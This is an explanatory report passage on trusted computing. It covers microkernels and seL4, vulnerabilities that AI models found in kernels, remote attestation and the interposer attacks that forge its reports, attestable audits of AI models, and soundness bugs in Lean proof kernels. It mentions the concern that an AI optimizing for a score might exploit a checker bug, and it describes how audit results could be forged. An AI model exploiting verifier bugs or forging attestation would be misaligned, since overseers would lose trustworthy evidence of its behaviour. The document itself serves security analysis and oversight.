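One of the 33 was in a wireless device driver. On Linux it could give an attacker control of the kernel, but on a microkernel the driver could reach little more than the Wi-Fi service and the programs that used the device. One of the 12 involved memory permissions, which any kernel has to manage, so a smaller kernel could contain the same mistake. One of the five was in a touchscreen driver whose hardware connection also let it replace the phone's startup software, which runs before the kernel.

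The application's data would be safe from 57 percent of the vulnerabilities. Biggs and colleagues emphasized a higher figure, the 96 percent that would no longer be critical, but that includes the 43 vulnerabilities that would still let an attacker read or change data.

They estimated the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which does not cover mistakes in their judgements. Heiser had helped create seL4, so he had a stake in the result. The study also compared a real system with an imaginary one that had no new flaws, although programmers would make mistakes in the code that separate services need to exchange messages. Heiser and his co-authors conceded that most existing applications do not protect themselves from the operating system in the way the study assumed.

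The driver example is still persuasive because its result follows from the driver's limited access and hardly depends on judgement. The estimates for shared services such as networks and files are much less certain.

In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser went further and called the design of Linux, Windows and macOS irreparably broken. He argued that proofs could not fix it, because the work of verification grows with the square of the code's size. Linux has 26 million lines of code and seL4 has 9,000, so by that rule Linux would take about 8 million times as much work to verify.

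AI-assisted proofs of the small xv6 kernel and Anthropic's proofs that some software libraries won't crash have since weakened the argument that verification takes too much work. Neither project shows that anyone could verify a kernel as large as Linux.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested separation against a "red team" of hired attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA says the red team could take over the systems remotely when the project started.

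Fisher, the program's founding manager, describes the new design in *Formal Methods at Scale*. The helicopter's mission computer talked to the ground station and directed a second computer that controlled the flight. The mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for all the security-critical code and the other for Linux and the camera software. The red team began the test with its own code already installed in the Linux partition and tried to get further.

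The testers had six weeks and more access than real attackers could expect, but they did not break out, according to a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The helicopter then flew a mission under attack in February 2017. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that the safety pilot never touched the controls. The attacks came from hostile camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

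This is better evidence than an ordinary failed break-in, because the attackers did not have to find a way in first. A more skilled team might still have succeeded. The improvement also cannot be credited to the small kernel alone, because the program changed many things at once. Its researchers generated the flight-control code from specialized languages and proved several properties of the whole system, including memory safety.

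Separation also protects less when the helicopter uses the camera's output to steer. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock on to a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft then circles that spot. In that mode, hostile camera software could presumably send false coordinates over a permitted channel, so the camera software would be part of the trusted base for any policy about where the helicopter flies.

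### Bugs around verified code

If proofs remove the flaws from one part of a system, the remaining flaws should be in the other parts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for them in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. They stay consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is hard to program correctly. All three systems had machine-checked proofs of that part.

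The researchers read the code, ran tests that lost or duplicated messages, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

- **Connecting code:** 11 were in the unverified layer between the verified program and the network, disk or operating system. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang. In one, the code assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece.
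- **Specifications:** two were in the statements that the developers had proved or checked. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. The researchers removed that protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.
- **Verification tools:** three were in the software around the verifier. One tool could report that any program was correct if the prover behind it had crashed.

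They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. They explain that a verified part can break a proven property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used unverified systems. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and far more users. The sample does show how much a protocol proof leaves out. Only 12 of the bugs, or 2 percent, were in the protocols, while 390, or 70 percent, were in storage and management tools.

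These results complicate the argument that a smaller trusted base means fewer serious breaches. All the bugs the researchers found were in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools. These typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of a trusted base that also included the operating system and the verifier. The researchers had concentrated on those parts, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, but line counts would not have helped to locate the bugs they did find.

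A 2026 test of lean-zip had a similar result. AI agents had proved this data compression library correct in the proof language Lean. sambowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code* that 105 million test runs exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs rely on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

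### What AI systems found in kernels and hypervisors

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a much larger search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy then checked their reports.

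The model found serious flaws in several kernels:

- **OpenBSD**, a system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.
- **FreeBSD** had a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service, which runs inside the kernel. It gave an outsider complete control of the machine.
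- **Linux** had many flaws. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four of them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The FreeBSD flaw illustrates the case for a smaller base. On a microkernel, file sharing would run as a separate program, so a mistake in it would not automatically give an attacker control of the kernel.

The model also found a flaw in a hypervisor component written in a memory-safe language. Such a language lets programmers switch off its memory protection in marked sections of code, which hypervisor programmers have to do to work with the hardware. The flaw was in one of these sections and let a hostile virtual machine write to the host's memory, although the model did not manage to build a working attack from it.

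Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and its staff could not yet describe most of the flaws because developers had not fixed them. But outside experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. The results show that serious flaws remained in large kernels after decades of human review and testing. They do not directly test the argument from size, because Carlini and colleagues gave no flaw rates per line and searched some kernels more than others.

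In April, the model could not break into Linux remotely, even after several thousand scans, because the kernel's other defences stopped it. By October, a newer, unreleased model had found a way to run code remotely on Linux machines without any action by their users. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) also describes attacks on Windows, Android and two browsers. Defences that only make an attack tedious offer less protection when a machine can do the work.

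### Flaws in a verified kernel

These searches found no reported flaw that contradicted a proof about a kernel. But seL4 did have security flaws in 2026, and some affected its verified versions.

The July release notes for seL4 (2026) list three vulnerabilities. The worst allowed an attacker to run code with the kernel's full privileges, but only in an unverified x86 version that hosts virtual machines. The other two also affected verified versions for Arm processors. One let a sufficiently privileged program crash the kernel through a cache operation. The other could let one program overwrite another program's register value.

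The cache flaw was in every earlier version for the affected processors. It did not contradict the proof that seL4 never crashes, because that proof assumed the cache operations were correct. The register flaw was in the code that switches between programs, which the proof also assumed was correct. Verifiers found some of the other problems fixed in that release while extending the proofs to new versions of the kernel.

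For the next release, seL4's developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover. seL4's announcement thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues, all of which were in unverified versions or in unproven parts of verified versions. A company that chooses seL4 for its proofs therefore has to check that the proofs cover the version it plans to use, and test the code they leave out.

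## How can a distant party check what a trusted machine is running?

A bank that rents a server benefits from a proof about seL4 only if the server runs a version that the proof covers. The bank can't inspect the machine in person, and if it asks the software for a version number, hostile software can send the expected one. With attestation, the hardware signs a report of what the machine has loaded.

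### Measured boot

The manufacturer puts a secret root key into the processor or a separate security chip, such as a PC's Trusted Platform Module. The root key usually certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its genuine chips, so anyone can trace a signature back to one of them.

The chip also needs a reliable record of what has started. A measurement is a hash of a program, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from the program's bytes. With the common formula SHA-256 it is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different program with the same hash. Each stage of the start-up measures the next stage before running it, and sends the result to the chip. The chip combines it with the contents of a register:

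new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software has no other way to change the register, which returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. A small routine in read-only memory measures the firmware, the firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. The right-hand column shows the result if someone alters the boot loader, changing its measurement from 205 to 206.

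| Stage | Measurement | Register, normal boot | Register, altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 205 (altered: 206) | 37 × 412 + 205 = 15,449 → 449 | 37 × 412 + 206 = 15,450 → 450 |
| Kernel | 731 | 37 × 449 + 731 = 17,344 → 344 | 37 × 450 + 731 = 17,381 → 381 |

The altered loader can't stop the firmware from sending 206, because that happens before the loader runs. But it can send a false measurement of the kernel. If it sends 694 instead of 731, the register ends at 37 × 450 + 694 = 17,344, which reduces to 344, and the alteration no longer shows. This works because the toy rule is easy to run backwards. With SHA-256, the loader would have to find the false measurement by trial and error, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

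The loader could also send the true kernel's measurement and then start a different kernel. If one stage's measurement is wrong, a verifier can't rely on anything recorded after it. Nothing measures the routine in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust it from the start.

To check the server, the bank goes through these steps:

1. The bank sends the server a random number.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the register's value, the random number and a public key that the server's software has just created.
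3. The bank checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the random number is its own, since otherwise the server could replay an old report.
4. The bank compares the register with the value it expects, here 344.
5. If they match, the bank encrypts its data with the public key from the report and sends it.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report establishes that a genuine chip recorded the measurements of this particular software when it started, but not that the software is correct. For example, an Arm machine whose copy of seL4 still had the cache flaw could have produced a valid report. The register also stays at 344 if an attacker breaks into the running system later.

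If the bank gets the expected value from the software's vendor, a match shows only that the server runs what the vendor shipped. With a reproducible build, the bank can instead compute the value from source code that people have examined.

Even a correct comparison may not tell the bank which machine will receive its data. Attested TLS adds attestation to the encryption that websites use. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify a genuine server and then encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

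### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

On an ordinary rented server, measured boot would let the bank identify the cloud company's hypervisor, but the bank would still have to trust it. Chip makers have tried to remove the hypervisor from the trusted base. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program set aside part of its memory as an enclave, which the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP give similar protection to a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. For both enclaves and confidential virtual machines, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, and the signed report covers the enclave or virtual machine instead of everything on the server.

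For the policy that nobody else can read the bank's data, the trusted base changes as follows:

| Part | Ordinary virtual machine | Enclave | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's program | inside | inside | inside |
| Operating system the program runs on | inside | outside | inside |
| Cloud company's hypervisor | inside | outside | outside |
| Processor and its firmware | inside | inside | inside |
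| Chip maker's attestation keys | not used | inside | inside |

A confidential virtual machine can run existing software with few changes, but its trusted computing base includes a complete operating system. An enclave leaves the operating system out, but programmers have to decide which part of their program goes inside the enclave.

Both designs also rely more heavily on the chip maker. Its firmware now does work that the hypervisor used to do. On Intel's TDX, for example, firmware controls the tables that map a virtual machine's memory. Every report's authenticity depends on the chip maker's keys, so anyone who obtained them could forge a report that passed the bank's checks.

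When researchers find a flaw in SGX, Intel can issue an update and let machines prove that they have installed it, a process that *SGX.fail* calls trusted computing base recovery. Leaks through the processor's timing and caches remain a problem. *TDXRay* (2026) observes that most deployments exclude these leaks from their threat models, and *SKYFALL* demonstrates a leak that exposes data from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

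Large AI models need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, so Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs have their own keys and sign their own reports. A confidential virtual machine on the main processor checks the GPU's report and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. A user who connects to that virtual machine relies on it to have checked the report correctly, so the trusted computing base now includes products from two chip makers.

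### Private AI services and audits

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, using servers built with Apple's own chips. Before an iPhone sends a request, it encrypts the data so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove or change them without detection. It promised to publish the software image behind each entry within 90 days so that outside researchers could inspect it.

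The log makes a targeted attack harder to hide. If Apple wanted to record one person's requests with altered software, that person's phone would refuse to use the server unless the altered image was in the log, where anyone could find it. Most users will never inspect the log, so they depend on researchers who do. Apple also designs the chips, controls their keys, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple altogether gains much less from it.

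AI laboratories are also interested because the same hardware could protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2024 OpenAI called for GPUs that could prove their identity and decrypt a model's weights only on approved hardware. In June 2025 Anthropic published research with the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which would keep customers' prompts and the weights encrypted except inside a small trusted environment.

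Audits of AI models raise a related problem, because a developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and an auditor doesn't want to reveal test questions that the developer could train on. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that each side load its secret into protected hardware, along with the audit code. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which the parties post in a public registry. A user who later connects to a model can check that it is the one in the registry. The paper's prototype ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 model.

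Such a result could show that the model with hash M scored 92 percent on the test with hash T, using the audit code with hash C. It would not show whether test T is a good measure of safety, which somebody else has to judge. The developer could also serve a different model afterwards, unless the machines that answer users provide reports too.

### Attacks between processor and memory

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that broke this hardware from outside the processor. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker had to control the server's system software and have brief physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a figure of three minutes for one attack.

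Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared in September. According to KU Leuven, the interposer cost less than 50 euros and left no trace. It redirected some memory addresses, so an attacker could change protected data or put old data back. WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published in October, only observed memory traffic. It extracted the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took under 45 minutes with second-hand electronics. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

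Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the type of memory used in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a tradeoff in the memory encryption. The first SGX processors, made for PCs, could protect up to 512 megabytes. To protect as much as a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a scheme in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose an address holds either "yes" or "no", which always encrypt to 8F and 3C. An attacker who learns which is which can read every later answer without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key by recognizing repeated values this way. Server designs had also dropped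 the checks that would detect altered or outdated data, which made Battering RAM possible.

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing one customer's data, because someone with the key can sign a false report on any computer, including one with no protection. The bank would find the signature, certificate, random number and register value all as expected. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine with every security update installed. They then ran AI programs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer.

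### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD accepted that the attacks worked but said their products had never promised to stop them. Intel (2025) said that its server memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It said an optional integrity mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are guarded. Intel did not change its position after the TEE.fail attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fixes, for the same reason.

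The companies could not have done much for existing machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption hardware in its current processors. AMD did issue updates for a flaw that let someone with physical access run code on its security processor, even though it considered this attack out of scope too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company announced tamper-resistant silicon in November 2026 for its Versal programmable chips, but not for the server processors in these attacks.

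Newer attacks go further. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts that runs at DDR5's full speed and drops chosen writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data and accepts it, because the data still decrypts correctly and the processor can't check whether it is current.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to forge a report without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any back door, and replaced its stored measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then signed the false measurement. In the toy example, this is like changing the register from 381 to 344 just before the chip signs. Intel's stronger integrity mode stopped them from tampering with other customers' machines but not from forging this report.

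| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost of the device | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | under €50 | protection against changed or old data |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | second-hand parts | secrecy of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | secrecy of the attestation key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | protection against old data |

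Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026 needed no physical access, so the companies' main defense does not apply to them. Both misused the Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and it worked every time. *Mior* (2026) then showed that an attacker could get the same result by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device he controls instead of to main memory. The security processor's start-up checks succeed, but the table that should protect customers' memory is never set up.

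These flaws are specific to how AMD's chips start up, and AMD may be able to fix them more easily than the memory encryption. But they allow the kind of attack by a cloud operator that SEV-SNP was supposed to stop.

### When the owner is the party being checked

Chuang and colleagues point out that server chips rely on the data center's operator for physical security, while many users choose these chips so that they don't have to trust the operator. For example, BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Its confidential virtual machines are supposed to hide customers' transactions from the operators who run them. A dishonest operator could use TEE.fail to see the transactions and trade ahead of them without detection.

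How much this matters depends on the owner's motives. A large cloud company has little to gain from robbing a customer and a great deal to lose. Attestation still helps protect the bank from a thief inside the company, who would need both control of the software and access to the right machine. But an AI developer that runs a safety audit on its own servers has unlimited access to the hardware and may badly want a good result. It could forge a report to claim it passed a test it never ran. It would be safer to run the audit on machines that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.

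Some blockchain projects have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only specific processors they know are in guarded buildings. Apple photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the process. These measures make security depend partly on locks, guards and inspectors again, as it did for the military in the 1960s.

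Checking is hardest when rival countries agree to limit AI development. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to confirm that it produced the recorded fingerprints. He also wanted governments to track where the chips went, because inspectors can't learn anything about machines in a secret data center from a declared machine's report.

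A country could tamper with its own chips, and it may distrust chips designed by a company in the rival country. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggested that states combine the chips' built-in features with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that each approach could catch violations another missed. They acknowledged that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attack.

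A separate device has the advantage that both sides can examine it. Suppose the country under inspection supplies 20 identical devices and has tampered with 10 of them. The inspectors choose five at random and take them apart. The chance that all five are sound is:

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 6/16 ≈ 1.6 percent

If the country tampers with only one device, the inspectors will probably miss it. But if they also choose at random which of the remaining devices to install, the tampered device has only a 1 in 20 chance of being used.

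These odds assume that inspectors can recognize tampering, and Wheeler's warning about comparing chips applies here too. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have met the same difficulty. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton described a warhead inspection device that used the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Inspectors can examine a chip that simple under a microscope, but Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors.

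## How do AI proof pipelines concentrate trust in a small checker?

A hardware report can be trusted only as far as the chip that signed it. Someone who receives a formal proof can instead check it on their own machine, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, an AI model or an attacker.

An AI proof pipeline can rely on a small checker because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if a stranger suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, so a fairly short program that knows the rules can check a proof it could never have found. Programmers call the core of such a program a kernel too, and it checks every step of a proof much as Anderson's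 reference monitor checks every access to a file. The software that searches for proofs, however large, can stay outside the trusted base.

### From LCF to proof-carrying code

Robin Milner used this principle in LCF, a proof system he developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the 1970s. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner designed the programming language ML for such systems. ML has abstract types, which are kinds of data that only a few chosen functions can create. In LCF, theorems were an abstract type and the chosen functions were the rules of logic. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or an error if the inputs don't fit together. The rest of the system could be any length, but it could create theorems only by calling these functions. Isabelle, the system used for the seL4 proof, follows the same design.

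The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had taken a different approach in Automath, a project he began in the late 1960s. Automath proofs were complete documents that a separate program could check. Researchers later used the term "de Bruijn's criterion" for the requirement that a proof system produce proofs a small, independent program can check. Ideally, the checker is simple enough for a sceptic to write one. An LCF system can save memory by discarding each step after checking it, but an outsider then has no finished proof to check with other software.

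In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to programs from strangers, under the name proof-carrying code. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that picks out network messages for an application. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a hostile one could do anything. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The machine's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "a filter may read only the packet".
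2. The stranger sends the filter's machine code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out from the code what statement would make it safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement.

Suppose a packet's bytes are numbered 0 to 63, and the filter reads byte i only after testing that i < 64. Step 3 produces the statement "if i < 64, byte i is in the packet", which is true. If an attacker changes the test to i < 65, step 3 produces a different statement, which is false when i is 64, so no valid proof of it exists. The owner has to trust the policy, the software for steps 3 and 4, and his own machine, but he doesn't need a signature or the name of the person who wrote the filter.

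### One theorem in Lean

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, stores complete proofs, as de Bruijn wanted. It is the most popular proof system among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

Suppose someone wants a proof that there is a prime number between 20 and 25. She writes a definition and a statement:

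```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ (k ∣ n)

theorem prime_between : ∃ p, 20 < p ∧ p < 25 ∧ IsPrime p
```

The symbols ∃, ∀, ∧, → and ¬ mean "there is", "for every", "and", "implies" and "not", and k ∣ n means that k divides n. A prime is a number greater than 1 that is not divisible by any number between 1 and itself.

An AI model writes the proof as a few commands, called tactics in Lean, that choose 23 and then try every k from 2 to 22. Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and expands them into a complete proof, covering all 21 values of k, in a much simpler core language. The kernel then checks each step and confirms that the result proves the statement. If the model had chosen 21, the proof would have failed at k = 3, because 3 × 7 = 21, and no tactics could have produced a valid one.

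The Lean reference manual points out that bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. But the elaborator also translates the theorem statement into the form the kernel checks, so a hostile file could change the notation and make the kernel check a different statement from the one a person reads. For proofs that may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that no one has reviewed, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

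After all this, people still have to trust several things:

| Part | What could go wrong | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | they mean something other than what the author intended | experts read them |
| Axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof | an extra one makes a false theorem provable | Lean lists the axioms a theorem uses |
| Kernel | it accepts an invalid step | other kernels check the same proof |
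| Compiler and supporting software | they make a correct kernel misbehave | people build kernels in different languages |
| Machine | a fault or an intruder changes the result | people repeat the check elsewhere |

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose the definition above omitted "1 < n". The number 1 would then count as prime, because there is no k between 1 and 1 that could divide it. An AI model asked to prove that there is a prime smaller than 2 could choose 1, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof because 1 meets the faulty definition, even though no actual prime is smaller than 2.

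Some mistakes make a statement false and therefore impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. This kind of mistake blocks the proof, but one that makes a claim weaker or easier to prove may go unnoticed.

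The difference matters for long definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list has no gaps, since a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in something extra.

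The formal theorem may also differ from the one in an accompanying paper. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found around 38 (13 percent) whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Such a mismatch would not make the Lean theorem false, but it would mean that the Lean check does not show the written argument is right. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns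 all possible texts, and an expert can still decide what one short statement means.

### When the kernel is wrong

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody had found one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs. Lean (2026) release notes from 22 July credit Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one. A hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it.

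Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no obvious gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a missing check on certain data types. To process these types, the kernel builds a temporary version of them. This version left out any parameter that did not appear in the type's fields, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put an invalid expression in such a parameter and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix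 an hour after his report.

The disproof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had a different bug, since fixed, that let the expression through. An attacker therefore had to exploit two unrelated bugs to get past both kernels. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because Carneiro had based that part on the official code, so rewriting a kernel in another language gives little protection if the programmer copies the original's logic.

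Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against storing proofs for a second checker. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one, and wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura described such cases, in which a cybersecurity AI supplied by OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other criticism, that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, is harder to answer, because the Collatz bug was in one of the kernel's more complicated features. He also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

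In September the security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside the kernel's logic, in a function that extracts pieces of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that the bug caused Lean to mark a nonsensical proof as correct. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded with kernels that are themselves verified. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains how he came to create one such kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under his close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This would rule out both programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm and flaws in Lean's logic.

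The proof assumes that con-leche's compiler works correctly. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, argues that a user should check a proof with both programs because the Rust and Lean compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

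There is some circularity here, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. But that would require the proof about con-leche to exploit the bug, and a later proof to exploit the resulting mistake in con-leche. Other kernels with different code make this even less likely.

AI developers have long worried that a system optimizing for a high score may exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

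### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he judged it unreadable and released only the Lean code, which has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, at about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

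Nobody could read the proof in a day, but the statement takes up only a few lines. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The formal statement excludes the negative even numbers, which are known zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It was already part of Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write it, and they had no opportunity to make it easier.

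Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November and certified the proof:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
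3. **Does it prove that statement?** The community wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
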